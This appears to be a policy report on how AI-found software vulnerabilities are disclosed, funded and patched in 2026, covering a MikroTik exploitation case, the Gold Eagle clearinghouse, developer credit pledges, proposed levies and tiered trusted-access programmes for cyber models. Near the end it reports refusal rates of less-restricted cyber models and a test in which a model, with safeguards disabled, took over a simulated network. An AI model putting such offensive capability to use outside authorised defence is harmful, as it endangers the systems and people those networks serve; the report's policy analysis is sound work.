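CERT Polska, the Polish national cyber response team, found six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. An attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a router that accepted logins over SSH, a common protocol for managing machines remotely. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) dates the first known successful attacks to 2 September at the latest. MikroTik released patched versions on 3 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik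 RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH*.

So attackers were using the flaws before customers could get the patch. CERT Polska does not explain how the attackers learned of the flaws. They may have found them independently, or the information may have leaked. Because of the private disclosure, MikroTik already had a patch almost ready, and CERT Polska confirmed that the patch stopped the attacks it had observed. Without the disclosure, MikroTik would have started work only after somebody noticed the break-ins. This is among the most direct evidence that sharing a finding protects people, though only those who installed the update were protected. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) reports that on 5 September scanners could reach the SSH service on at least 122,500 MikroTik devices from the internet. The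 scan did not check how many of them still had the flaws.

CERT Polska then published its description of the bugs sooner than planned, without the attack code. The patched software was already public, and people had begun to reconstruct the bugs by comparing it with the old version, so waiting longer would mostly have kept administrators from learning about them.

The researchers had used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, through a government access programme. The team reports that the agent set up and restored test machines, compared software versions and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. The agent worked especially well when it treated a protocol as a sequence of stages and tried skipping, repeating or reordering them. The researchers chose where to look, repeated each result on a clean machine and judged what an attacker could do with it. They found that preparing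 the laboratory and verifying results took the most labour. So even when a model does the searching, producing a finding that a maker can act on quickly still takes skilled people a lot of time.

Disclosure can also cause disruption without an attack. When flaws in PHP became public in October, some operators of government websites in Europe and elsewhere doubted that they could patch before being attacked, and took their sites offline. In The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, seven security professionals all expected more such episodes but disagreed about whether more disclosures would mean more successful attacks. Stenberg was one of those who doubted it, because he thinks the flaws that AI models find tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. If he is right, many of the unpatched flaws on Anthropic's list are less dangerous than their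 number suggests. Nobody has yet measured how many break-ins patching the others has prevented.

Flaws are easiest to deal with in systems that nobody uses yet. HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving it cuts an attacker's work to roughly its square root. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at list prices, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

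No one had deployed HAWK, so no hospital had to install anything. If Anthropic had found the weakness five years after adoption, users would have faced a long and expensive replacement. This is a good reason to test proposed standards early with the strongest models. The case also shows that a developer will sometimes do this when no law requires it, though a result like this brings the developer considerable prestige.

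### Gold Eagle

The US government has responded to the backlog of vulnerability reports with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as a way to receive and patch vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists six officials as its formal members: the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA. CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, do most of the daily work.

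A report should pass through it as follows.

1. Intake. A developer, researcher or company submits a suspected flaw. The institute helped the government build the platform that receives it.
2. Validation. Software, partly based on AI, sorts the submissions and picks out those that deserve a closer look.
3. Removal of duplicates. If five people have reported the same flaw, the maintainer should hear about it once.
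4. Disclosure. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, an existing system through which the institute's coordination centre contacts software makers. ExecutiveGov reports that VINCE remains CISA's main tool for this.
5. Patching. The clearinghouse ranks the flaws, helps to coordinate repairs and spreads word of the patches. Makers still write them, and operators still install them.

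It also tries to stop several agencies or companies from scanning the same code at once.

Gold Eagle has few public results so far. At the launch, the White House said it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities from several industries, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). In late October, CISA's Jay Gazlay said the platform was still preparing for its expected load. MeriTalk's account of his talk doesn't give the number of flaws validated, reported or patched. Anthropic's dashboard has faults, but it at least includes enough information for outsiders to identify them.

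Much of the expert criticism concerns capacity. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre cannot afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months before a person reads them. This government office would then have the same kind of backlog that Anthropic has with its outside firms. Moussouris also pointed out that avoiding duplicate scans "only works on the people inside the tent". Other researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly.

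Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it will probably receive only a small share of new flaws. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to use it when a flaw needs national coordination and otherwise to go straight to the maker. That may be sensible, because an email is enough for a flaw in one small library, but someone has to reach all the operators when the flaw is in software that runs thousands of substations. However, several private clearinghouses also opened in 2026, including ones from IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Lorenc's own company, and it is unclear who should tell whom first.

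Others object to the Treasury's leading role. It was chosen partly because large banks were early users of Mythos, but it lacks the trust that researchers and maintainers have built with the coordination centre and CISA over decades. According to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the scheme's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share. Alex Stamos would rather restore CISA's lost staff than build something new, and thinks the private sector is already doing a great job of coordination. His view of the private sector seems too favourable, given curl's month-long closure.

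Lorenc's doubts about the need for government validation are more persuasive. He called the worry about false reports "a bit outdated" now that organisations have learned to use the models well, and the ENISA and CERT-EU result supports him. The shortage is of people who can repair flaws and install patches. Krell, a practitioner, said that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes require. He added that federal agencies already miss mandatory deadlines for patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*.

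Gold Eagle might do the most good at the end of the process, when operators decide what to patch. The government knows things about foreign hackers and criminal gangs that maintainers don't, and it can use that knowledge to identify the few patches that matter this week. It can also tell operators who cannot patch an old control system what to do instead. Lorenc considers this "a really important role for the government", and most of the experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed viewed it more favorably than any other part of the plan. Moussouris wants the Treasury to record a baseline now, since without one nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.

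### What a duty to share would change

If a law required developers to immediately report every flaw their models find, Anthropic would have to send maintainers roughly 28,000 unchecked candidates. If the outside firms' success rate held for these, most would be real, but a large share would be less serious than the model claimed. Maintainers, who are already asking for fewer reports, would probably take longer to get to the dangerous flaws.

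The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The EU designed these reporting rules before AI sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* warns that companies may struggle to investigate and report flaws within the deadlines, and that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may struggle to process the reports.

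A narrower duty looks more useful. Once a person has confirmed that a flaw is real and serious, the law could give the developer a fixed time to tell the maintainer. This would cover the confirmed flaws that Anthropic is holding back for lack of capacity. The obvious way to comply would be to pay for more reviewers and report-writers, which is an ordinary business expense for a company of Anthropic's size. But a developer could avoid the duty by confirming fewer flaws, so the law would also have to set some expectation about how quickly developers review findings that their models rate as critical.

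Maintainers would need some control over the pace of reports. A project could ask for serious flaws first, for a proposed fix with every report, or for a pause like curl's. Anthropic already voluntarily accommodates some of these requests. A statute that overrode them to speed up reporting would be worse than the present arrangement. When a maintainer cannot handle the reports at all, the developer could meet its duty by offering an engineer to write and test the patch, if the project wanted one.

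The duty would make the most difference to companies that share less than Anthropic does. Anthropic's dashboard, despite the discrepancies Garrity found, lets outsiders count reports and patches, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep it running or its rivals to publish an equivalent. A requirement to publish the same few totals (flaws confirmed, reported and patched, with the age of the oldest unreported one) would take little work to meet and reveal nothing an attacker could use. It would also show whether a developer was leaving serious flaws unreported, which maintainers can now learn only if the developer chooses to tell them.

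## Paying for defence: credits, grants and levies

Somebody has to pay the engineers who write and install patches. During 2026 the largest developers pledged roughly $1.15 billion to outside defenders, nearly all of it in use of the developers' own models, with some training and technical help. Cash donations with published amounts total between $15.5 million and $18 million, less than 2% of the $1.15 billion figure.

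### What the developers have pledged

In order of date, the main pledges of 2026 were these, with credits at list price.

| Developer | Amount | Form | Recipients | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5m | Cash | Python Software Foundation | Two years from January |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | $12.5m together | Cash | Open-source projects, through two Linux Foundation programmes | From March |
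| Anthropic | Up to $100m | Credits | Project Glasswing participants | Research preview, from April |
| Anthropic | $4m | Cash | The same two programmes ($2.5m) and the Apache Software Foundation ($1.5m) | Paid |
| OpenAI | $10m | Credits | Security firms and researchers | From April |
| OpenAI | No published sum | Engineers' time, subscriptions, credits | Open-source projects in Patch the Planet | From June |
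| OpenAI | Up to $1m | Credits, access, technical help | US states and utilities after attacks on water systems | Before September |
| Anthropic | $35m | Credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software | From August |
| OpenAI | $1bn | Subsidised access, training, support | Essential services and other defenders short of money | Six months from September |

OpenAI says in one passage that the $1 billion for its Daybreak for Frontline Defenders programme covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, but in another it describes the whole sum as subsidised access. OpenAI is "targeting it to be consumed over the next six months", so March 2027 seems to be the date by which it hopes defenders will have used the support, not necessarily the date the support ends. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor funding.

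Anthropic meant its $100 million in credits to cover substantial use of Mythos Preview during the research preview. Afterwards, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure use). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the further $35 million, called the Defender Advantage Fund, which begins with a few large pilot grants. The first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million were Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). All four are security specialists, which can use credits immediately.

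The cash is harder to add up because some of it may well have been announced twice. In March the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, announced the $12.5 million for its security programmes Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts its own share at $2.5 million, one-fifth of the total, and Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* names five contributors. An equal split would make Anthropic's share $2.5 million too, and in April Anthropic announced that it had donated that amount to the same two programmes.

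Some of the funding for Akrites, a joint effort to fix flaws in open-source software, may not be new. The Linux Foundation reports that Akrites' founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are committing engineers, expertise and funding. But SecurityWeek reports that the seed money comes from Alpha-Omega, which the same companies already funded.

Anthropic's other grants are easier to trace because the recipients announced them. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the Python programming language, announced a grant of $1.5 million (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Apache Software Foundation (2026) says its $1.5 million will support infrastructure, security and its community. OpenAI has also agreed to support the Rust programming language, and the Rust Foundation's *On OpenAI’s Support for Rust* lists a fund for maintainers as one possible channel for that support.

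Companies other than frontier AI developers have announced larger sums. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to their Project Lightwell, and the much smaller Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). These companies sell software security to businesses, so their commitments are partly investments in their own products and aren't directly comparable to donations.

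Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much of its credits defenders have used. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval to use Daybreak, its cyber defence service. Split equally, that would be $500,000 each to use in six months. At a more realistic $50,000 each, OpenAI would need 20,000 organisations to use the full sum. Even $50,000 is a lot for a small utility to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's test network cost $168, so $50,000 would pay for almost 300 such runs, and someone would have to review the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* sensibly proposes judging the programme by whether those 2,000 organisations become 20,000.

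### Patch the Planet pays for people

Among the developers' larger programmes, Patch the Planet comes closest to paying for labour. OpenAI runs it with Trail of Bits, whose engineers work on open-source projects. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that OpenAI helps fund the work.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers begin each engagement by discussing what the maintainers need. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce the findings, discard duplicates and false alarms, and correct the severity ratings. They write and test patches in the form the project prefers, and the maintainers decide which to accept. The first participants included curl, Python and Go.

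The models save some of the engineers' time. In less than a day, one engineer used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab, which bombards software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimates that this would ordinarily take at least several weeks. But OpenAI concedes that its models "produce a high volume of false positives", so an engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it.

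A selected project gets one engineer for one week and six months of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive individual subscription. The week helps somewhat, but 1,376 of the 2,055 issues Trail of Bits engineers had reported still had no patch at the company's latest count.

Trail of Bits chose to publish enthusiastic comments from maintainers who took part. One was glad to leave the checking and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. Another contrasted the findings with other AI-generated reports, which were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". A third expected to need a while to get through everything. The maintainers mostly praised the engineers' judgement, which usage credits alone would not have given them.

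### Why a dollar of credits is not a dollar of cash

Giving away $1 million in credits costs an AI company only what it spends running the models, while a $1 million cash grant costs it the full amount. Recipients can hire people with cash but not with credits. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), the Institute for Progress think tank's plan for defending American software, calls for AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap access to their models. It acknowledges that this would cost the companies much less than that, because they sell tokens at a profit.

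The developers don't publish the size of that gap. Suppose that supplying $1 of use at list price costs the developer 40 cents in computing. Here is what $1 billion of use would then cost it under different terms.

| Terms | Defenders pay | Computing costs | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, and defenders use all of it | $0 | $400m | Loses $400m |
| Free, and defenders use half | $0 | $200m | Loses $200m |
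| Half price, and defenders use all of it | $500m | $400m | Gains $100m |

The last row matters because some of OpenAI's help is a discount. A week after the $1 billion pledge, OpenAI offered every verified government body its standard Daybreak service at half the commercial price and the more specialised version at full price. If the assumed cost is about right, OpenAI would make money on both. It is unclear whether these sales count towards the $1 billion. The Next Web complains that OpenAI has not explained what discount the figure represents, and without that outsiders cannot work out what the pledge costs.

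The real cost could also be higher than in the example. Trainers and support engineers draw full salaries. When computing power is scarce, a defender's free run may also displace a paying customer's, costing the developer close to the list price.

OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025, or about $10 billion per half-year. A pledge of $1 billion over six months would be 10% of that at list price and 4% at the assumed cost. OpenAI's revenue has grown since, so the true shares are lower. Even 2% or 3% of revenue would be a large contribution by the standards of corporate giving, provided defenders use the credits and most of the credits are free.

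Credits can also be worth less to the recipient than their face value. A utility that would never have bought $50,000 of AI testing might prefer $20,000 in cash, which it could spend on a new firewall or a contractor. The developer also sets the list price, and if it doubled that price, existing credits would buy half as much while the pledge's dollar value stayed the same.

### What credits cannot buy

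Many operators of critical infrastructure need more workers who understand both digital threats and the physical systems they protect (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The Next Web notes that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers".

Replacing old equipment is a separate expense. The Institute for Progress cites figures showing that American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, and that 53% of their medical devices contain critical vulnerabilities. If the manufacturer no longer supports an infusion pump, the hospital may have to buy a new one.

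The backlog of reports suggests that maintainers mostly lack time. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* welcomes both Anthropic's credits and its donations, but credits don't replace the wages a maintainer loses by doing unpaid work. OpenAI seems to recognise that needs vary. Applicants state on its form whether they want access, funding or both, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*.

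OpenAI also accepts that access is useful only to people with the training and support to use it. It is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. The pilot gives an initial group access, guided training and hands-on help. This looks like the most promising part of the programme for small utilities, since a hundred of them could share a few experts whom none could afford alone. OpenAI's earlier offer to water systems also combined credits with technical help. By OpenAI's account, teams used both to check code and settings, write patches and confirm the fixes without interrupting the water supply.

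Some critics worry that subsidised access is a way of finding customers. The Next Web notes that the programme installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking, while both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public. The worry is reasonable given how soon a developer could recover its costs. If we again assume that supplying the models costs 40% of their price, $50,000 of credits costs the developer $20,000. If the utility then spends $30,000 a year, the developer makes $18,000 a year before other expenses and recovers the cost of the credits in a little over 13 months.

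A free trial can still prevent a break-in, and the utility may be happy to pay afterwards. But it may also build its procedures around one company's tools and then be unable to afford them or switch easily. Cash would avoid this, as would credits that work with any developer's models, but a developer has much less reason to offer either.

### Industries that pay by law

A compulsory charge could raise cash that defenders can spend on whatever they need. American oil and drug companies have paid such charges for decades, and New York will start charging the largest AI developers in 2027.

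| Charge | Who pays | Rate | Who spends it | On what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Refiners and importers of oil | 9 cents a barrel (2017 to 2025) | Mainly the Coast Guard | Clean-up and compensation |
| Drug-review fees | Drug companies | About $4.7m per application with clinical data (fiscal year 2026), plus annual fees | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reviewing drugs |
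| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue of $500m or more | A proportional share of an office's running costs | State Department of Financial Services | Overseeing developers |

Congress created the oil fund in 1986 but did not authorise its use until 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The company responsible for a spill must pay first. The fund pays when nobody can identify that company, when it refuses, or when the costs exceed the legal limit on its liability, and the government then tries to recover the money. Responders can therefore start work without waiting for a court ruling.

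That feature would suit AI well. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital may not learn for weeks, if ever, whose model it was. A fund could pay for the recovery immediately and pursue the developer later. But the oil fund mostly pays after the damage, and defenders also need engineers before an attack.

The fund's history also contains two warnings. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again for all of 2019, so compulsory funding can stop just as voluntary funding can. The tax also depends on how the law defines oil, and an AI levy would raise harder questions of definition. In 2011 the tax authorities decided that oil from Canadian tar sands did not count as crude oil under the law, which exempted it from the tax even though it can spill like any other oil.

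The drug fees began in 1992, when companies were complaining that the FDA took too long to review new medicines. Congress let the agency charge for applications and use the money to hire reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell by roughly half between 1993 and 2001. The law also requires Congress to maintain its own spending on reviews, so that the fees add to public money rather than replace it. Small companies can have the fee for their first application waived.

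These are useful models for a levy on AI, as is spending the money on salaries. A similar fee could pay for the analysts that Katie Moussouris says Gold Eagle's coordination centre cannot afford. But drug companies accept the fees because they get faster decisions in return. AI developers would get less for their money, since the main beneficiaries would be hospitals and waterworks.

The fees have also given the drug industry influence over its regulator. They now cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs, and the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A defence fund that depended on money from OpenAI and Anthropic might likewise hesitate to report that the companies' programmes were failing, unless the law fixed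 its income for several years and kept the developers off its board.

New York's charge is the smallest of the three and none of the money goes to defenders, but it shows that a legislature can identify AI developers and bill them. The law covers companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and charges those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge the law.

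### Proposals to make AI companies pay

No bill introduced in Congress by December 2026 appears to charge AI developers specifically for outside cyber defence. The closest proposal is from former CISA director Jen Easterly, who wants the United States and its allies to set up a $1 billion fund for open-source security, "anchored" by contributions from frontier AI companies. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the fund would map and test a billion lines of critical code by the end of 2028. It would strengthen the riskiest parts, rewrite some of them in safer programming languages, and pay maintainers and reviewers directly. A government could make the AI companies' contributions compulsory or leave them voluntary.

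Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs supports Easterly. He contrasts Anthropic's $100 million in credits for finding flaws with its $4 million for repairing them, and says a company selling the ability to find bugs should "help fund the fix, not just the find". The contrast is a little unfair, because partners can also use credits to write patches, but the imbalance in cash is real. He also rejects the objection that the fund would make every technology company liable for how people use its tools. He argues that the obligation should grow with a company's influence, and that the economy is coming to depend on frontier developers for protection.

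The objections to Easterly's plan are mostly practical. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, another security company, fears a loop in which AI produces many doubtful findings, more AI fixes them, and the fixes introduce new flaws. That is a good argument against spending the fund on automated repair but a weak one against paying maintainers. Lewis and Calderone both doubt that anyone could keep the map of open-source code accurate for long. In *Let's Coordinate Before We Raise Another Billion Dollars*, Shimel (2026) argues that coordination should come first, which is fair given how many clearinghouses opened in 2026.

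The Institute for Progress proposes combining $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years, from governments, philanthropists and industry, with $1 billion a year of AI access. Developers would agree to provide the access, perhaps in exchange for faster data centre permits. The direct funding would pay people to inspect patches and work with maintainers, and pay companies and nonprofits to build tools for small defenders. OpenAI alone has since pledged as much access over six months as the institute wanted from the whole industry in a year. The developers have offered nothing close to $2.4 billion in direct funding.

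Actual tax proposals have had purposes other than cyber defence. In August three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax AI companies on the tokens their systems take in or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the tax rate would rise with unemployment and that the money would create jobs for people displaced by AI. Some of those jobs would be in modernising infrastructure, which might include replacing old control systems, but security is not the aim. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Senator Mark Kelly has suggested AI firms contribute to a fund for workers, but has not specified an amount or whether the contribution would be a tax.

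The investor Mark Cuban proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, Digital Today reports. Tokens are easy to count but a poor measure of danger. At 50 cents, the tax would add 0.4% to the price of Mythos Preview's output and 50% to that of a model priced at $1 per million tokens, although Mythos is far more useful to an attacker. Cuban would also exempt open-source models. This would spare small developers, but models that attackers can run without safeguards would also go untaxed.

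Another approach is to charge developers after the harm has occurred. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that developers whose models contributed to a rise in cyberattacks repay part of what the public spent on recovery. The idea is modelled on a Vermont law that charges large fossil fuel companies for the state's climate damage. Frazier concedes that this works only if the state can fairly determine each company's share, which he calls "a big if", and Vermont was still working out how to divide the bill.

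A levy on revenue would not require counting tokens or tracing attacks. At 0.5%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $100 million a year, enough to employ 500 engineers at $200,000 each. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so each engineer would cover a hundred of them, with no money left for hospitals or maintainers. The water systems would still get more hands-on help than any developer has promised them so far.

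The levy might lead developers to cut their voluntary programmes, and they could pass part of the cost on to customers, including defenders. Foreign companies that release open-weight models would probably pay nothing. Legislators could make the cuts less likely by letting developers deduct from the levy the audited cost, rather than the list price, of the credits they give away. Developers would then have to disclose that cost, at least to the auditor.

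## Access to the most capable models for testing defences

Free credits do not help defenders if the developer will not give them access to the models they need. Anyone can buy access to the public version of a frontier model, but that version refuses much of what a realistic network test involves, such as writing an exploit or getting past a login. Trusted access programmes are meant to give approved defenders models that will do this work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each developed a process for choosing whom to admit, and the US government began to take part in those decisions.

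### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic describes early access as a window of time for defenders. Early access protects a system only if the system is patched before attackers get a similar model.

To finish in time, a defender must get access to a model, find and fix the flaws in its own systems, and install the patches by the time attackers get a comparable model. Suppose attackers get one 7 months after the first defenders do, the top of the range that AISI measured for open-weight models in July. The other figures here are invented. A bank that gets access at once and needs three months for the work has four months to spare. A hospital that needs nine months finishes two months late even if it gets access at once, and eight months late if it first waits six months.

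Slow defenders therefore need access earliest, yet developers have mostly admitted fast ones first. This order is defensible because a hospital runs other people's software, and it usually gains more from an early search for flaws by the software's maker than from its own search. But only the hospital can test how it has set up its network, including whether it has weak passwords or forgotten machines.

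The dates for Anthropic's Mythos models show how the window worked in practice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic begins admitting about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a version with safeguards, goes on general sale, and existing participants can move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government directive |
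| August to November | Open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview, if AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months holds |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without using the model directly |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply for direct access to Mythos 5.1 |

Most defenders could therefore first apply for a Mythos model in October, six months after the partners received one in April and late in AISI's window. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, so the window would close in December at the earliest. On that forecast, the October applicants still had some time, though probably not enough for a hospital. However, they got a newer model than the one the April partners had started with.

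### Anthropic's list

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Members could search their own code, examine compiled programs without the source code, secure individual machines and run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in.

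The April group had no public application process, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Under a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models refused fewer requests from vetted security teams.

On 6 October Anthropic opened that scheme to the Mythos models and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

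| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
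| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual must show a government identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will need phishing-resistant authentication. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or an edited report of a past test.

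A small water company could probably meet the first set of conditions with some help, but it could rarely meet the second because it has no team of testers. It would have to hire an approved testing firm, and that firm would need Anthropic's separate permission to work for clients.

Every tier bans denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. If a Red Team or Specialized customer on Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its user limit, all of its approved workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

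Under the new arrangement, existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. New applicants for that tier must show that Red Team Access would not be enough, and operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them. A utility that joined in June may therefore have permissions that an identical utility applying in November could not get.

### OpenAI's tiers

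OpenAI took the opposite approach. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, and in April added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month as Glasswing, argues against confining these models to "a very small number of approved partners". Most readers probably recognised Anthropic as the target, though the paper doesn't name it.

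The paper instead proposes stricter vetting, monitoring and security requirements as the model becomes more powerful or refuses less. Its approach gives priority to organisations that protect thousands or millions of others, and still lets OpenAI move a user to a lower tier or remove access when it detects abuse.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its Daybreak service in May and added two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue is for everyday defence, such as investigating incidents and checking patches. Red is for penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker.

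Red users get far more help with advanced work than Blue users do. OpenAI tested how often its models answered requests for such work, including ways to bypass a login or chain several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, answered 95% of them, while the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that Blue users get answered 2% and the public version answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. So Blue may well help a team that sorts alerts, but a team needs Red to find out what an intruder could do to its network.

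Blue has also become less useful as models have improved. Under OpenAI's rules as of late November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models. It does so on GPT-6 Astra only if the user's organisation also has approval for Red, and on GPT-6.2 Astra only if the organisation also switches Red on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval. Most Blue account holders who test their own systems with the strongest Astra model will therefore meet the same refusals as the public. They cannot repeat the test that alarmed British officials, in which that model took over AISI's simulated network, because AISI had disabled the safeguards.

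OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, so independent researchers and unpaid maintainers, who find and fix many of the flaws in open-source code, ordinarily can't get access to its least restricted models, though it has made a few exceptions. OpenAI also warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

OpenAI's programme has about ten times as many participants as Anthropic's Glasswing. In April, OpenAI planned to reach thousands of vetted defenders, according to Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), and by September it had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organisations by June. These figures may overstate OpenAI's lead, because its count may include many Blue users, whose access is much narrower than a Glasswing partner's. Both totals are far below the hundreds of thousands of organisations,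 researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimates will probably need the most advanced tools.

By the autumn the two designs looked alike, because Anthropic had replaced its list with tiers and OpenAI was limiting its strongest cyber models to a selected group within a tier.

### Results without the model

Developers can also reach more defenders by sharing a model's output without giving them access to the model. OpenAI expanded its partner programme along these lines on 10 August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and others as partners that can use the models in their products and in work for customers. Customers receive findings and fixes, but only the partners have access to the models.

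Anthropic announced something similar 11 days later. It argues that risk is greatest when a malicious person can steer a model directly, and much lower when users can only receive a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. For example, a customer's patching tool might run Mythos 5 in the background, but the customer could not ask the model for an exploit.

This suits a water authority with two engineers, who would struggle to run a frontier model safely themselves. OpenAI made the same point in April, when it planned to reach small hospitals, school districts and utilities through intermediaries. But the authority now depends on two companies instead of one and has to pay the intermediary. The arrangement also works better for scanning code, which produces a list of flaws, than for an attack exercise, which somebody has to direct from start to finish.

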